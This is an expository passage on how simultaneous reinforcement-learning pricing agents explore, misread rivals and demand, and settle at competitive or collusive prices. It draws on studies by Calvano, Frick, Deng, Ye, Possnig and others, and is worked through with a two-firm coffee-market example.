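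If both coffee firms charge 4, one firm would evaluate a price of 5 by calculating 16 − 18 = −2, without its rival ever seeing that price. HolmesParker and colleagues report that CLEAN rewards performed five times as well as the next-best method in a congestion problem with up to 1,000 agents.

To use this method, a firm needs its rival's price and the demand formula. A researcher can take both from a simulation, but a real firm would have to estimate them. Colby and colleagues developed an approximation that needs less information, in which each agent records the average reward that followed each of its own actions. It achieved 94 to 98 per cent of the performance of exact CLEAN rewards in several tests, but only 75 per cent in one. A pricing firm that never explores openly may also have few records for some prices, because it can record the reward for a price of 5, for example, only in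 rounds when it charges 5.

Private exploration also does not prevent several agents from changing their policies at once. Colby and colleagues give the example of 100 agents, 20 of which each calculate that changing their own policy would help if all the others kept theirs. When all 20 change together, the result may be worse than before. Three Cournot firms playing best responses fail in the same way. In some of the experiments, agents did better with approximate rewards than with exact ones, which Colby and colleagues attribute to fewer agents changing their policies at once.

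In *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) let deep Q-learners explore but discard the episodes that exploration spoils, which are those whose total reward falls outside a range typical of successful coordination. The learners consistently found the best joint policy in a firefighting game based on the climbing game. This approach is riskier for competing firms, because a very bad round that a firm discards may mean that a rival has permanently cut its price.

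### When nobody buys

If one coffee firm charges 4, the other sells 14 − 2p units at a price of p, and nothing at 7 or above. If it draws its trial prices evenly from 0 to 20, about 65 per cent of them produce no sales. More responsive demand raises this share. If both the own-price and cross-price effects double, the Nash price falls to 2.33, and a firm whose rival charges that price sells nothing above 3.67, so about 82 per cent of its trial prices produce no sales. This links elastic demand to poor learning more directly than the limits on step size do, because it concerns how much of the price range a learner can usefully explore.

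Zero sales carry some information. A firm that keeps a table learns that a price of 9 is worse than a price of 4, but 9 and 15 look equally bad because neither produces any sales.

If two firms both charge 12, either one has to cut its price by more than 1 to make a sale. If both charge 20, the cut has to be more than 5. Whether a firm finds a large enough cut depends on how it explores. When both charge 12, a firm that sometimes picks a random price from 0 to 20 will make a profitable sale in about half of its trials, and a single trial at 8 would earn it 42. A DDPG firm usually tries only prices close to its current one. If its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, it will cut its price by more than 1 about once in 3.5 million rounds.

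Firms can start there without any malfunction, because an untrained actor network often outputs values near the middle of its range. If the researcher allows prices from 0 to 24, both firms may begin at about 12.

The trap also depends on the shape of the demand curve. Under the logit demand that Murthy and Pandey used, sales never reach zero. If both firms charge the maximum price of 2, each still serves 1.8 per cent of buyers, and either could increase its profit 40 per cent by cutting its price to 1.9. A complete loss of demand therefore cannot explain their two failed runs at prices of about 1.4.

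### An economy in which buyers learn too

The coffee firms' customers follow a fixed formula, so a large enough price cut always brings them back. In the simulation by Curry and colleagues, the customers are learning agents too, and they earn their money by working for the firms. If they have stopped working and have nothing to spend, a price cut may not bring them back.

Each round represents three months. The 100 consumers decide how many hours to work, which firm to work for, and how much of each firm's product to buy. Each of the 10 firms chooses a wage from 0 to 44 and a price from 0 to 2,500 for the next round. Firms make goods from labour and capital, and differ in how much they rely on each. The government sets taxes on income and profits and shares the revenue equally among the consumers. Consumers want goods and leisure, firms want profit, and the government wants high social welfare.

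Curry and colleagues argue that independent training often fails in this economy because each agent's actions can change everyone else's rewards and constraints. A firm that tries a high price reduces what consumers can buy with their wages, and a government that tries a high tax reduces the wages. In both cases, the consumer's reward falls even though its policy has not changed. Random trials do more harm than good on average because most actions in the model make someone worse off and few make anyone better off.

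In the paper's formula for consumer welfare, an hour of work lowers a consumer's utility by 0.005, and the first unit of any product adds about 1. Ignoring taxes, an hour at a wage of 11 buys 0.022 units at a price of 500, which is well worth the effort. At a price of 2,500, it buys only 0.0044 units, so the consumer is better off not working. If all the firms try high prices and low wages for long enough, consumers can correctly learn not to work. The firms then have no labour and no goods to sell, and a price cut by one firm has no effect.

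Curry and colleagues used two devices to prevent this. The first is an export market, which buys goods left over after the consumers have shopped, up to a fixed quantity per firm. It pays whatever the firm charges, as long as the price is above a minimum. A firm with very high prices can therefore still make some sales if it has goods to sell.

The other device is a staged training schedule, or curriculum:

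1. The consumers train alone while prices and wages are fixed above zero and taxes are zero.
2. The range of prices and wages widens gradually. The firms choose within it at random and do not yet learn, so the consumers experience all kinds of offers.
3. The firms start to learn alongside the consumers.
4. The range of tax rates widens in the same way, and finally the government starts to learn.

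The consumers' dislike of work starts low and increases over time, so they do not give up working early in training. Each type of agent gets a strong incentive to vary its actions when it starts to learn, and this incentive then weakens. By the time the firms begin learning, the consumers already buy more at low prices than at high ones, so the firms have a demand curve to discover.

### What the staged training achieved

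With the export market, training led to several outcomes in which people worked, produced and shopped. Consumption was lower where prices were higher, and people worked more where wages were higher, though the link between wages and work was weak. Once firms started learning, they quickly raised prices and cut wages, and consumers' rewards fell. Some firms charged high prices and relied on exports, while others charged less and also sold to consumers.

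Most runs without the export market ended with little work, production or consumption, despite the staged training. One outcome was much better, so a working economy was possible but hard to reach. Curry and colleagues attribute the poor outcomes to very low wages rather than high prices. They say they added the export market because firms could get stuck at extremely high prices, but they do not report seeing this when they left it out.

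The export market also gives firms guaranteed revenue. A firm that can export 100 units at 2,500 each takes in 250,000 per round even with no domestic customers. Above the minimum price, this part of demand is completely inelastic. The improvement may therefore come as much from guaranteed sales as from better learning, and it does not show that firms facing only elastic demand would settle.

To test for equilibrium, Curry and colleagues retrained one type of agent at a time and measured its improvement as a share of what that type had gained during the original training. In the worst of ten runs, the improvement was below 3 per cent for consumers, 10 per cent for firms and 1 per cent for the government. Apart from a few anomalies, it was below 0.2, 5 and 0.1 per cent respectively. The measured improvements are lower limits on how much each type could have gained by changing its behaviour.

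The test also treats all ten firms as one player, because they share a network. Taken literally, such a test would pass a price of 5.5 in the coffee market, where the two firms cannot gain by changing their prices together but either could gain by changing its price alone. The Nash price of 4 would fail. The extra training does reward each firm for its own profit, so it may detect some individual gains, but it does not cleanly test whether any single firm would want to deviate.

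The economies with almost no production passed the test too. When nobody works, firms gain little by changing their prices, and consumers gain little from working if wages are close to zero. Such an economy can be an equilibrium, which no one type of agent can escape by itself. The coffee firms stuck at 12 were in a different position, because either could earn a profit immediately by cutting its price enough.

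Curry and colleagues write that training collapsed "much more often without curricula", but they give no figures. They did not remove the parts of the schedule one at a time, so it is unclear whether the order of training, the gradual widening of prices or the low initial penalty for working matters most. The export market is the only feature for which they published results with and without it. They also did not vary the amount of exploration on its own. Their explanation is plausible, but the staged training would also help if the problem were that consumers need more time to learn.

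When a firm introduces a pricing algorithm in a real market, its customers already know how to shop. In that respect, the staged schedule is more realistic than starting with every agent untrained, and a collapse among untrained agents is weak evidence about established markets.

### An earlier collapse that began at the optimum

*Macroeconomies as Constructively Rational Games* (Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion, 2015) provides more direct evidence that exploration can ruin a working economy. Its simulation of 10 consumers and 3 firms started from the conditions a fully informed planner would choose. The agents did not know this, so they tried other decisions in search of something better.

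In each period, firms hire workers, produce goods, sell them and only then pay wages. A firm that cannot pay goes bankrupt and leaves the market permanently, and no new firms enter. Its workers lose some of their pay and have less to spend in the next period, which puts the remaining firms at risk. Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion found that early exploratory mistakes could spread this way and start a downward spiral from which the economy did not recover. Unemployment grew in most of the cases with poor results.

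The four decision rules tested were Q-learning, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, and two methods that plan ahead using forecasts of wages and prices. Poor results occurred with all four, so Q-learning cannot be the sole cause. Even the rule with the best results, which planned a fixed number of periods ahead, could do badly. Consumers' average utility was 2.08 under the planner, but with this rule it settled at about 0.5 in one case, where agents based their forecasts on all past periods and had fewer options to explore. It fell to about −1 in another, where agents remembered only the latest period.

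Long memories generally helped, but Sinitskaya and Tesfatsion point out that this was partly because the economy had started near its best state. Agents with long memories could recall how well their first decisions had worked and return to them. In an economy that starts badly, long memories could hinder the agents.

The bankruptcy rule makes the damage last longer than it would in most pricing simulations. A coffee firm that tries a price of 20 loses one round's profit and can return to 4 in the next. In this economy, a firm that makes a similar mistake may disappear, along with its jobs. The experiment is good evidence that exploration can start a collapse, but the lack of new firms may explain why the economy did not recover.

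### More recent simulated economies

Some newer macroeconomic simulations avoid the conditions for this kind of collapse. In *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learning households decide how much to consume and work, but both choices are kept between 0.01 and 0.99 of the maximum "for numerical stability", so no household can stop buying or working altogether. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) builds on the same model and trains the households with PPO. Their wages and returns on capital follow from their productivity, so no learning firm can drive buyers away by trying a high price. The model reproduces textbook results in two special cases, which shows that many deep learners can reach sensible outcomes in a shared economy but doesn't test Curry and colleagues' account.

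Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, come closer, because their households, firms, central bank and government all learn. They compared independent learning with a method that explicitly searches for strategies close to a Nash equilibrium. The independent learners ended with higher regret, meaning they could have gained more by switching strategy. This supports the view that independent learners in such economies can stop short of equilibrium. However, regret does not measure whether trade has collapsed. The closed economy of Curry and colleagues shows that agents can have almost nothing to gain from switching when hardly anyone is working or buying.

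## What firms cannot observe

A rival's trial price would do less harm if a firm could recognise it as a trial. Usually it can't, because it sees only some of what determines its profit, a situation known as partial observability. A pricing agent may lack information about:

- its rivals' current prices, since all the firms choose at the same moment
- their costs, which affect whether a high price is likely to last
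- their stocks, because a rival that sells out sends its customers elsewhere
- their learning rules, without which a price of 3 could be either a one-off trial or a new policy
- the state of demand.

Public prices give a firm only some of the information it needs about its rivals. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* gives the example of an Amazon seller that cannot easily track every rival because it also competes with other websites and local shops. A centralised critic supplies the missing information only during training.

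### Two explanations for the same fall in sales

Suppose that both coffee firms charge 4 and sell 6 units each. In the next round, one firm sells only 5. Its rival may have cut its price to 3, or the rival may still charge 4 while weaker demand has reduced the 10 in the demand formula to 9. In both cases, the firm now sells 13 − 2p units at a price of p. Its best price for the current round is 3.75, and it earns 15.125 at that price.

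The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts of the rival's next price. If the rival cut its price to 3 as a trial, its best response to the firm's price of 3.75 is about 3.94, so the firm should expect it to raise its price again. Both prices can then return to 4. If demand has weakened for both firms, the rival has lost sales too and its best response has fallen from 4 to 3.75, so the firm should expect a price cut. Prices then settle at about 3.67 for as long as demand stays weak. A learner can ignore this difference if it maximises only current-round profit, but not if it also values later profits or has to order stock in advance.

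*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied Q-learning firms that chose quantities and saw the market price. Demand was random, so a low price could mean either weak demand or extra output from a rival. According to *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), these learners still colluded. Their strategies resembled those in a 1984 model by the economists Green and Porter, in which an unexpectedly low price sets off a temporary price war. Weak demand can therefore start a price war even when no firm has raised its output. An observer who saw only the prices might think that learning had become unstable.

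### Price experiments that move together

Unseen prices can also bias a firm's estimate of its own demand, and collecting more data does not remove the bias. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* analyses sellers that each repeat three steps:

1. The seller picks a central price and, over a batch of rounds, charges slightly more or slightly less.
2. It fits a straight line to its sales and its own prices, along with any rivals' prices it can see.
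3. It works out which price would earn the most if the line were correct, and moves its central price part or all of the way there.

Suppose that neither coffee firm sees the other's price, and that one of them raises its price from 4 to 4.1. If the rival stays at 4, the firm sells 0.2 fewer units, so it correctly estimates that a price rise of 1 reduces its sales by 2 units. If the rival always tries 4.1 in the same rounds, the firm gains back 0.1 units from the rival's customers, so it loses only 0.1 units overall and estimates a reduction of 1 unit. If the rival always tries 3.9 in those rounds, the firm loses 0.3 units and estimates a reduction of 3 units. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because the firm attributes the whole change in sales to its own price, although the rival's price, which it left out, caused part of it.

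Let *A* be the average change in the rival's trial price that accompanies a rise of 1 in the firm's own. It equals the covariance of the two firms' experiments divided by the variance of the firm's own. The firm then estimates a slope of

2 − *A* × 1

where 2 is the true effect of its own price and 1 is the cross-price effect. On a straight demand line, profit is greatest when sales equal the margin times the slope. Each firm sells 10 − p when both charge p, so the central price settles where

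10 − p = (p − 1)(2 − *A*)

which gives p = (12 − *A*)/(3 − *A*). The paper sets production costs to zero, but the reasoning is the same with the coffee firms' cost of 1.

| How the two firms' experiments move | *A* | Estimated slope | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In exact opposition | −1 | 3 | 3.25 | 15.19 |
| Independently | 0 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Together in three rounds out of four | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 19.44 |
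| Exactly together | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 20.25 |

Independent experiments lead to the Nash price. When a firm tries a high price, its rival's trial price is as likely to be high as low, which makes the firm's demand estimate noisier but does not bias it. With identical experiments, each firm estimates its demand as 10 − p, which is what it sells when both firms charge the same price, so it unknowingly charges the joint-monopoly price. The price of 4.6 in the third case is also the Cournot price in this market, so an observer could mistake firms that set prices from biased demand estimates for firms that compete in quantities.

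The paper takes its name from "conjectural variation", an old term in economics for a firm's expectation that its rivals' prices will change whenever it changes its own. The sellers in the paper have no such expectation and may not know that they have rivals, but their biased estimates lead them to the price that a firm with that expectation would choose.

The price of 5.5 results from a measurement error that happens to benefit both firms, not from a threat of punishment. If one firm ran a single experiment on its own, it would find that raising its price reduces its sales by 2 units rather than 1, and that cutting its price would increase its profit.

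The paper gives several reasons why experiments might move together. Marketplaces limit how often software can update prices, some repricing services change many clients' prices on one schedule, and holiday sales lower many prices at once. These reasons suggest some correlation but do not show how strong it is. In most simulations, each learner draws its own exploration noise, so this source of bias should be absent. But prices can also move together because of a shared trend, as in the earlier replay-buffer example.

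### When the biased estimates settle

*Conjectural Variations* proves that prices converge if each seller's demand responds strongly enough to its own price. With linear demand and no negative values of *A*, the condition for every seller *i* is

Σ (1 + 3A_ij) b_ij < 2b_ii

where the sum runs over its rivals *j*. Here b_ii is the number of units the seller loses when it raises its own price by 1, and b_ij is the number it gains when rival *j* does so. In words, twice the effect of the seller's own price must exceed the sum of the cross-price effects, each weighted by how closely the experiments move together. A rival whose experiments are independent counts once, while an unseen rival whose experiments match the seller's exactly counts four times. Correlated experiments therefore raise prices and also make convergence harder to guarantee.

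For the coffee firms, the condition is 1 + 3*A* < 4, so the guarantee holds when *A* is at least 0 and less than 1. When the firms' experiments move exactly together, *A* is 1 and the theorem does not apply. The outcome then depends on how far the firms move after each batch. If they move all the way to their calculated best prices, firms that start at the same price reach 5.5 at once, but firms that start at 4 and 5 go to 6 and 5, then to 5 and 6, and keep swapping forever. If they move only part of the way each time, the gap closes and both end at 5.5.

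Even where the theorem applies, convergence is slow. The typical price error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. The proof requires the experiments to become smaller over time while the batches grow longer, and it assumes that every seller uses this method. So the proof does not cover DQN or DDPG, although their critics can have the same bias if they receive only the firm's own price.

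### Seeing some rivals but not others

If a coffee firm can see its rival's price, it can include that price in its estimate. It then finds the true slope of 2 even when the experiments are correlated, and prices converge to 4. This works only if the two prices sometimes move separately. If they always move together, the firm cannot tell from any amount of data which price changed its sales, and the paper's algorithm leaves the firm's price unchanged.

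In markets with more firms, seeing some of the rivals can push prices below the Nash level. *Conjectural Variations* describes a market in which several small sellers watch one large seller but not each other. Suppose that all the experiments vary by the same amount, and that each small seller's experiments have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with those of another small seller. If the small sellers saw no rival's price, *A* between them would be 0.3 and would push their prices up. Once they account for the large seller's price, it becomes

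(0.3 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = −0.37

After accounting for the large seller's price movements, the positive correlation between the small sellers' prices becomes negative. Each small seller therefore overestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, and charges too little. If the small sellers could also see each other's prices, this bias would disappear and prices would rise back to the Nash level. Letting sellers see some of their rivals' prices can therefore move a market further from equilibrium, even when letting them see all of those prices would move it closer.

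### Firms that see the state of demand

Ye tested the value of information about demand with two tabular Q-learners acting as firms. They sold an identical product that cost nothing to make, and the firm with the lower price served the whole market. In each round, demand was randomly low or high, with monopoly prices of 3 and 5 respectively. Both firms remembered the prices from the previous round. Ye varied the discount factor, which sets how much the firms valued future profits, and whether they could see the current state of demand before choosing a price.

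| Firms that see current demand | Profit each (discount factor 0.96) | Profit each (discount factor 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.02 | 3.63 |
| Only one | 6.63 | 1.92 |
| Both | 6.92 | 3.38 |

These are averages for the most common pricing pattern in each case, from 1,000 simulations per setting. The firms would earn 8.5 each if they shared the monopoly profit.

In both columns, the firms earned most when neither could see demand. They earned slightly less when both could see it, but informing only one firm nearly halved both firms' profits when the discount factor was 0.76. Ye explains this by the greater temptation to undercut when demand is high. Two informed firms often learned to reduce that temptation by charging less when demand was high, and to keep prices higher when it was low. When only one firm is informed, the other sees its rival's low price but not the reason for it.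 It responds as if it had been undercut, and prices end up low in both states of demand. Buyers gain from the low prices, so the firms' lower profits don't show that the market works badly.

The outcome also depended on what the firms remembered. With a discount factor of 0.96, the most common pattern was a constant price, which averaged 2.66 and appeared in 49 per cent of simulations. In another 28 per cent, both firms charged more when demand was high. Ye points out that the firms remembered the last prices but not the state of demand at the time. They could not tell a price of 3 charged in a weak market from the same price in a strong one, which made a constant price easier to learn. When Ye added the previous state of demand to their memory, charging more in strong markets became the most common pattern, at 57 per cent. Ye also reduced exploration more slowly in that version, to give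 the learners time to fill a larger table, so memory may not explain the whole change.

Firms take longer to learn when they have more information. The firms needed about 2.3 million rounds on average to settle when demand varied and they could see it, compared with 1.7 million when demand was always low and 1.9 million when it was always high. Remembering past prices expands the table much faster, and a second round of prices would take the coffee firm's table from 8,281 states to more than 68 million. A neural network avoids a table of that size, but it still needs enough experience to learn which differences matter.

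### Firms that remember past prices

A firm that can see its rival's past prices can tell a price cut from a fall in demand, and can punish the cut. Ye tested for punishment by forcing one firm to undercut the usual price by 0.5 and then letting both firms follow their learned strategies until prices recovered. Constant prices were common with a discount factor of 0.96. A firm that undercut them earned, on average, 81 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned if demand was low at the time of the cut, and 91 per cent if demand was high. Prices took seven or eight rounds to recover.

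When the discount factor was 0.76 and the firms charged less in strong markets, undercutting was profitable about 55 per cent of the time. Ye concludes that this pattern fails the test for collusion, even though it earned the firms more than a constant price did. Memory makes it possible for firms to punish undercutting, but high prices among firms with memory do not prove that they do so.

A learner with no memory of past rounds cannot punish rivals for their earlier actions. Rawat trained Q-learners of this kind in a quantity market where the symmetric Nash equilibrium was 3 units each, and they ended at 2.95 on average. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves that two Q-learners without memory spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run if they keep exploring at a very low rate. High prices in simulations of such learners are therefore a sign that training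 stopped too early.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* varied how many rounds of past prices firms using deep Q-learning could remember. The firms share a resource with limited capacity, such as computing power, and customers care about both the price and how crowded the service is. Each firm chooses from ten prices between 0.05 and 0.95. With two firms, both 0.05 and 0.15 are Nash prices. Firms that remembered no past prices consistently settled at 0.15, the more profitable of the two. When firms remembered more rounds, they sometimes settled on higher prices, though these stayed well below the price that would maximise their joint revenue.

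The study describes these higher prices as collusion, but it reports no test in which one firm undercuts the other. Its results also fit the simpler explanation that firms with more to remember had not finished learning. Remembering two rounds gives each firm 10,000 possible histories. With this much memory, an example in which exploration declined slowly still reached the Nash price of 0.15, but the price ended at about 0.35 when exploration declined faster. With three firms, one remembered round and the slower decline, prices fell to 0.05, the only Nash price in that market. Memory seems to make prices above the Nash level possible, but how much the firms explore affects whether they reach them.

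*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that memory greatly enlarges the range of possible outcomes. The researchers prove that learners with a finite memory can learn many equilibria of a repeated game with a probability as close to one as desired. Most of these equilibria do not exist for firms that do not respond to anything they observe. The researchers also warn that a Q-learner's table can converge to an equilibrium while its actual profits during learning do not.

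### Which information makes the Nash equilibrium learnable

Both the kind and the amount of information that learners use affect whether they can settle at the Nash equilibrium. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, proves this for two actor-critic learners that choose quantities. The market price is either high or low, and a low price becomes more likely as total output rises. Both firms see the same state, A or B, and each learns an output for each state. Producing the one-round Nash quantity in both states is always an equilibrium, but the firms can learn it only if it is stable, meaning that they return to it after small departures.

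Suppose the rival produces slightly more than the Nash quantity. This has an immediate effect, because the firm's best response in a single round is to produce a little less. There is also an effect through the state. The firm's output changes the chance of each state occurring in the next round, and the rival's output may differ between the two states. The equilibrium is unstable if

|R + D_A + D_B| > 1

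where R is the slope of the one-round best response and D_A and D_B measure the effects through the state. When demand is linear and the products are identical, R is −0.5. The equilibrium is then stable only if D_A + D_B lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

Possnig compares two ways of defining the state:

- The state is the last price, with A for low and B for high. Extra output makes a low price more likely. That reduces the chance of moving from A to B and increases the chance of moving from B to A by the same amount, so D_A and D_B cancel out. The firms can learn the Nash equilibrium whenever it is stable for firms that ignore the past.
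- The state switches after every low price and stays the same after every high one. Extra output now makes a switch more likely in both states, so D_A and D_B add up. If their sum is large enough, the firms never settle at the Nash equilibrium.

Both definitions have only two states, so memory size does not explain the different results. The switching state records whether the number of low prices so far is odd or even, and this can support collusion. The firms restrict output in state A and produce a lot in state B. A firm that produces more in state A makes a switch to the unprofitable state B more likely. In state B, high output makes a low price likely, which takes both firms back to A.

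Possnig proves that in some markets this collusive equilibrium is stable and the Nash equilibrium is not. In a simulation, learners that started near the Nash equilibrium moved away from it and ended near the collusive one, without prices diverging or trade collapsing. But the theorem shows only that such markets exist, and it requires both firms to use the same unusual state. The proof also assumes that each critic becomes accurate apart from a small, smooth error, and it does not rule out cycles.

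Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, extends the theory to firms that set prices and applies it to limits on the data that pricing algorithms may use. Such limits may have mixed effects, because hiding past prices from firms stops them from punishing each other but also brings back the bias that raises prices if their experiments are correlated.

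Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach a stronger conclusion about memory. In their model, firms remember a fixed number of noisy public signals, such as past market prices. Longer memory never lowers, and may raise, the smallest of the firms' own profit estimates. In a repeated Cournot market, suitable settings of the learning rule make every long-run outcome collusive if the firms are patient enough, remember enough and receive accurate enough signals.

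This conclusion depends heavily on how the firms learn. Each firm in the model holds an explicit belief about its rivals' strategies, tests that belief against what it observes and replaces the belief if it fails the test. The firm also occasionally replaces a belief that passes, but less often when its expected profit is higher. The least profitable firm is therefore most likely to disrupt the current outcome, and the outcomes that last are those in which even that firm does well. DQN and DDPG usually reduce exploration on a fixed schedule whatever the firm earns, so the theorem does not show that longer memory would make them collude.

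## When simultaneous learners settle, and at what prices

Many simultaneous learners settle, but researchers use different criteria for calling a market "converged". Some check whether profits have levelled off, some whether the firms' policies have stopped changing, and some whether any firm could gain by changing its policy. The coffee market stuck at a price of 3 would meet the first two criteria but fail the third.

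### Q-tables that learn to punish

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Two firms each have a unit cost of 1, and a logit formula determines what share of buyers choose each firm or buy nothing. The Nash price is 1.473 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.925. Murthy and Pandey's market has the same demand, but the cost and every price are 1 lower.

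At the Nash price, a firm's own-price elasticity is about 3.1, while market elasticity is about 0.34. About 94 per cent of potential buyers buy from one firm or the other, and few of them stop buying when both prices rise. A pair of learners that settles in this market therefore shows that elastic demand for each firm's product does not always prevent settling.

Each firm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round, so its Q-table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Frick reports that Calvano and colleagues counted a run as converged once each firm's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which took about a million rounds. They measured the outcome with a profit index that is 0 at the Nash profit (0.223 for each firm) and 1 at the monopoly profit (0.337). The Q-learners settled on prices well above the Nash level and answered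 price cuts with temporary price wars.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Q-learners in the same market and reached a profit index of 0.86. Once the markets had settled, they forced one firm to undercut its rival by charging its one-round best response. The rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first firm ended up worse off.

A fixed policy can also mean that a firm has stopped testing alternatives. In one experiment, Tran and Yu use an exploration schedule from Calvano and colleagues, under which a firm picks a random price in about 2 per cent of rounds after a million rounds, but in only one round out of 160,000 after three million. This decline in exploration also contributes to collusion. As Frick points out, a firm cannot learn to collude with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival never punishes a price cut.

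### Deep learners and coarse price grids

In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler trained pairs of PPO, DQN and Q-table learners in this market and in two others. In the other two, production costs nothing, total demand is 1 − p, and all buyers go to the cheaper firm. One of them also limits each firm's sales to 0.6 units. In both, the Nash price is 0 and the monopoly price is 0.5.

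Each experiment ran 20 times, for 100,000 rounds with the deep learners and a million with the Q-tables, and the profit index is averaged over the last 10,000 rounds. The final column below, calculated separately, gives the index for the most profitable one-round equilibrium with equal prices when firms can choose only among 15 evenly spaced prices.

| Market | PPO | DQN | Q-table | Best equilibrium on the price grid |
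|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit demand | About 0 | About 0.1 | About 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Cheaper firm serves everyone | About 0 | About 0.3 | About 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Cheaper firm sells at most 0.6 | About 0.34 | About 0.3 | About 0.5 | 0.49 |

The coarse grid makes some competitive outcomes look collusive. In the market where the cheaper firm serves everyone, the lowest grid price above zero is 1/14, or about 0.071. If both firms charge it, each earns 0.033. A firm could undercut only by charging zero, which would earn it nothing, so 0.071 is an equilibrium, with a profit index of 0.27. DQN's index of about 0.3 may therefore reflect nearly competitive play. With logit demand, a price of about 1.505 is also narrowly an equilibrium on the grid, and its profit index of 0.12 is close to DQN's result.

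The Q-tables were clearly above the grid equilibria in the first two markets. In the third, their profits alone would be consistent with an equilibrium, but Deng and colleagues report that the prices clustered near the monopoly level.

Deng and colleagues set no common standard for convergence because PPO never stops exploring and a DQN policy can shift after a long stable period as the contents of its replay buffer change. Instead, they ran each method until prices and profits looked steady. They did not retrain one firm to search for a better response. Their evidence that the deep learners reached equilibrium is that profits were close to a calculated benchmark.

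With logit demand, the deep learners' prices clustered tightly while the Q-tables' prices varied widely. In the other two markets, the deep learners' prices were more dispersed and the Q-tables' prices less dispersed. This fits the claim that elastic demand makes deep learners less steady, because a firm's demand is far more elastic when the cheaper firm takes every buyer. A simpler explanation, however, is that a firm earns nothing at any price if its rival charges 0, so it has no reason to stay at the Nash price.

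Deng and colleagues also tested deep learners against a fixed rival. Their test was more demanding than the one by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues, whose fixed rival left no profit to earn. They trained two Q-tables together, froze one of them and had a deep learner compete with it in the logit market. Against DQN, the frozen firm charged about 1.8 and DQN settled at about 1.6. The one-round best response to 1.8 is about 1.61, so DQN found it almost exactly. PPO also settled at about 1.6, against a frozen rival that charged about 1.75. The strategy the Q-table had learned against another Q-table did not deter an unfamiliar rival from undercutting.

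Firms using Q-tables also settled at different prices depending on what they remembered. They settled near the Nash price if each firm remembered only its own last price, and above it if each remembered both firms' last prices. Prices were lower when firms remembered both prices for two or three rounds instead of one, but this difference may only reflect too little training. With three rounds of both prices, a table has about 171 million entries, and a firm that learns for a million rounds can update less than 1 per cent of them.

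### Testing whether high prices are best responses

Frick used the same logit market but let firms choose any price from about 1.43 to 1.97. The learners used soft actor-critic, a deep method that gives the actor a bonus for varying its actions and adjusts that bonus during training. Frick ran 100 pairs for 50,000 rounds each, a twentieth of the number that Calvano and colleagues' Q-tables needed. If firms changed prices every hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years.

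Profits first fell towards the Nash level and then rose. The final profit index averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. Frick gives 0.4 as a benchmark for "uniform pricing". If this means prices drawn uniformly at random from the allowed range, the average pair earned less than firms pricing at random would have, so an index of 0.3 is weak evidence of collusion by itself.

To test whether the learned strategies deterred undercutting, Frick switched off learning and randomness and let each pair play for 50 rounds. All the pairs held steady prices. Frick then made one firm charge its one-round best response to the rival's last price, before letting both firms return to their learned policies. The deviation lost money or gained nothing in 36 per cent of tests. In those cases, the rival cut its price for a round, after which both prices gradually climbed back.

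In the other 64 per cent, the firm could have earned more by deviating, though usually only slightly. Across all the tests, the average gain was 0.06 per cent and the median was 0.003 per cent. These figures spread the gain from a single round's deviation over 100 rounds, so a gain of 0.06 per cent is worth 6 per cent of one round's profit.

The share of deviations that were unprofitable did not rise steadily as collusion grew. It was 41 per cent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 29 per cent after 30,000 and 36 per cent at the end. Near the Nash price, a firm has almost nothing to gain from deviating, so a deviation can be unprofitable without any punishment. When Frick repeated the deviation for five rounds, 83 per cent of the previously unprofitable deviations remained so. This check is useful, but it covers far fewer strategies than retraining a firm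 would.

A pair can also settle at more than one price. In one run that Frick mapped in detail, the same trained policies returned prices to a high level after a small deviation but moved them to roughly the Nash price after a large one.

Frick's results for PPO conflict with those of Deng and colleagues. In Frick's market, PPO reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. In Deng and colleagues' version, which used the same demand formula, the index ended near 0. Their learners could choose from only 15 prices and trained for 20 times as long, and Frick does not report whether PPO's prices later fell. If those prices stayed high, the choice of algorithm alone does not determine where prices settle.

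### Limited stock and a final round

Airlines and hotels have to sell a fixed stock by a known date. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, gave each of two firms 8,800 units to sell over 20 rounds, with the same logit demand. The limited stock raises the Nash price from 1.471 to 1.693, because a firm that undercuts its rival may run out. The monopoly price stays at 1.925.

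In theory, a known final round should prevent collusion. Nobody can punish a price cut in round 20, the last round, so both firms should compete in it. Threatening to compete in round 20 therefore can't deter a price cut in round 19, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. This argument gives a single competitive equilibrium when stock is unlimited, but the usual proofs of uniqueness don't apply when stock is limited.

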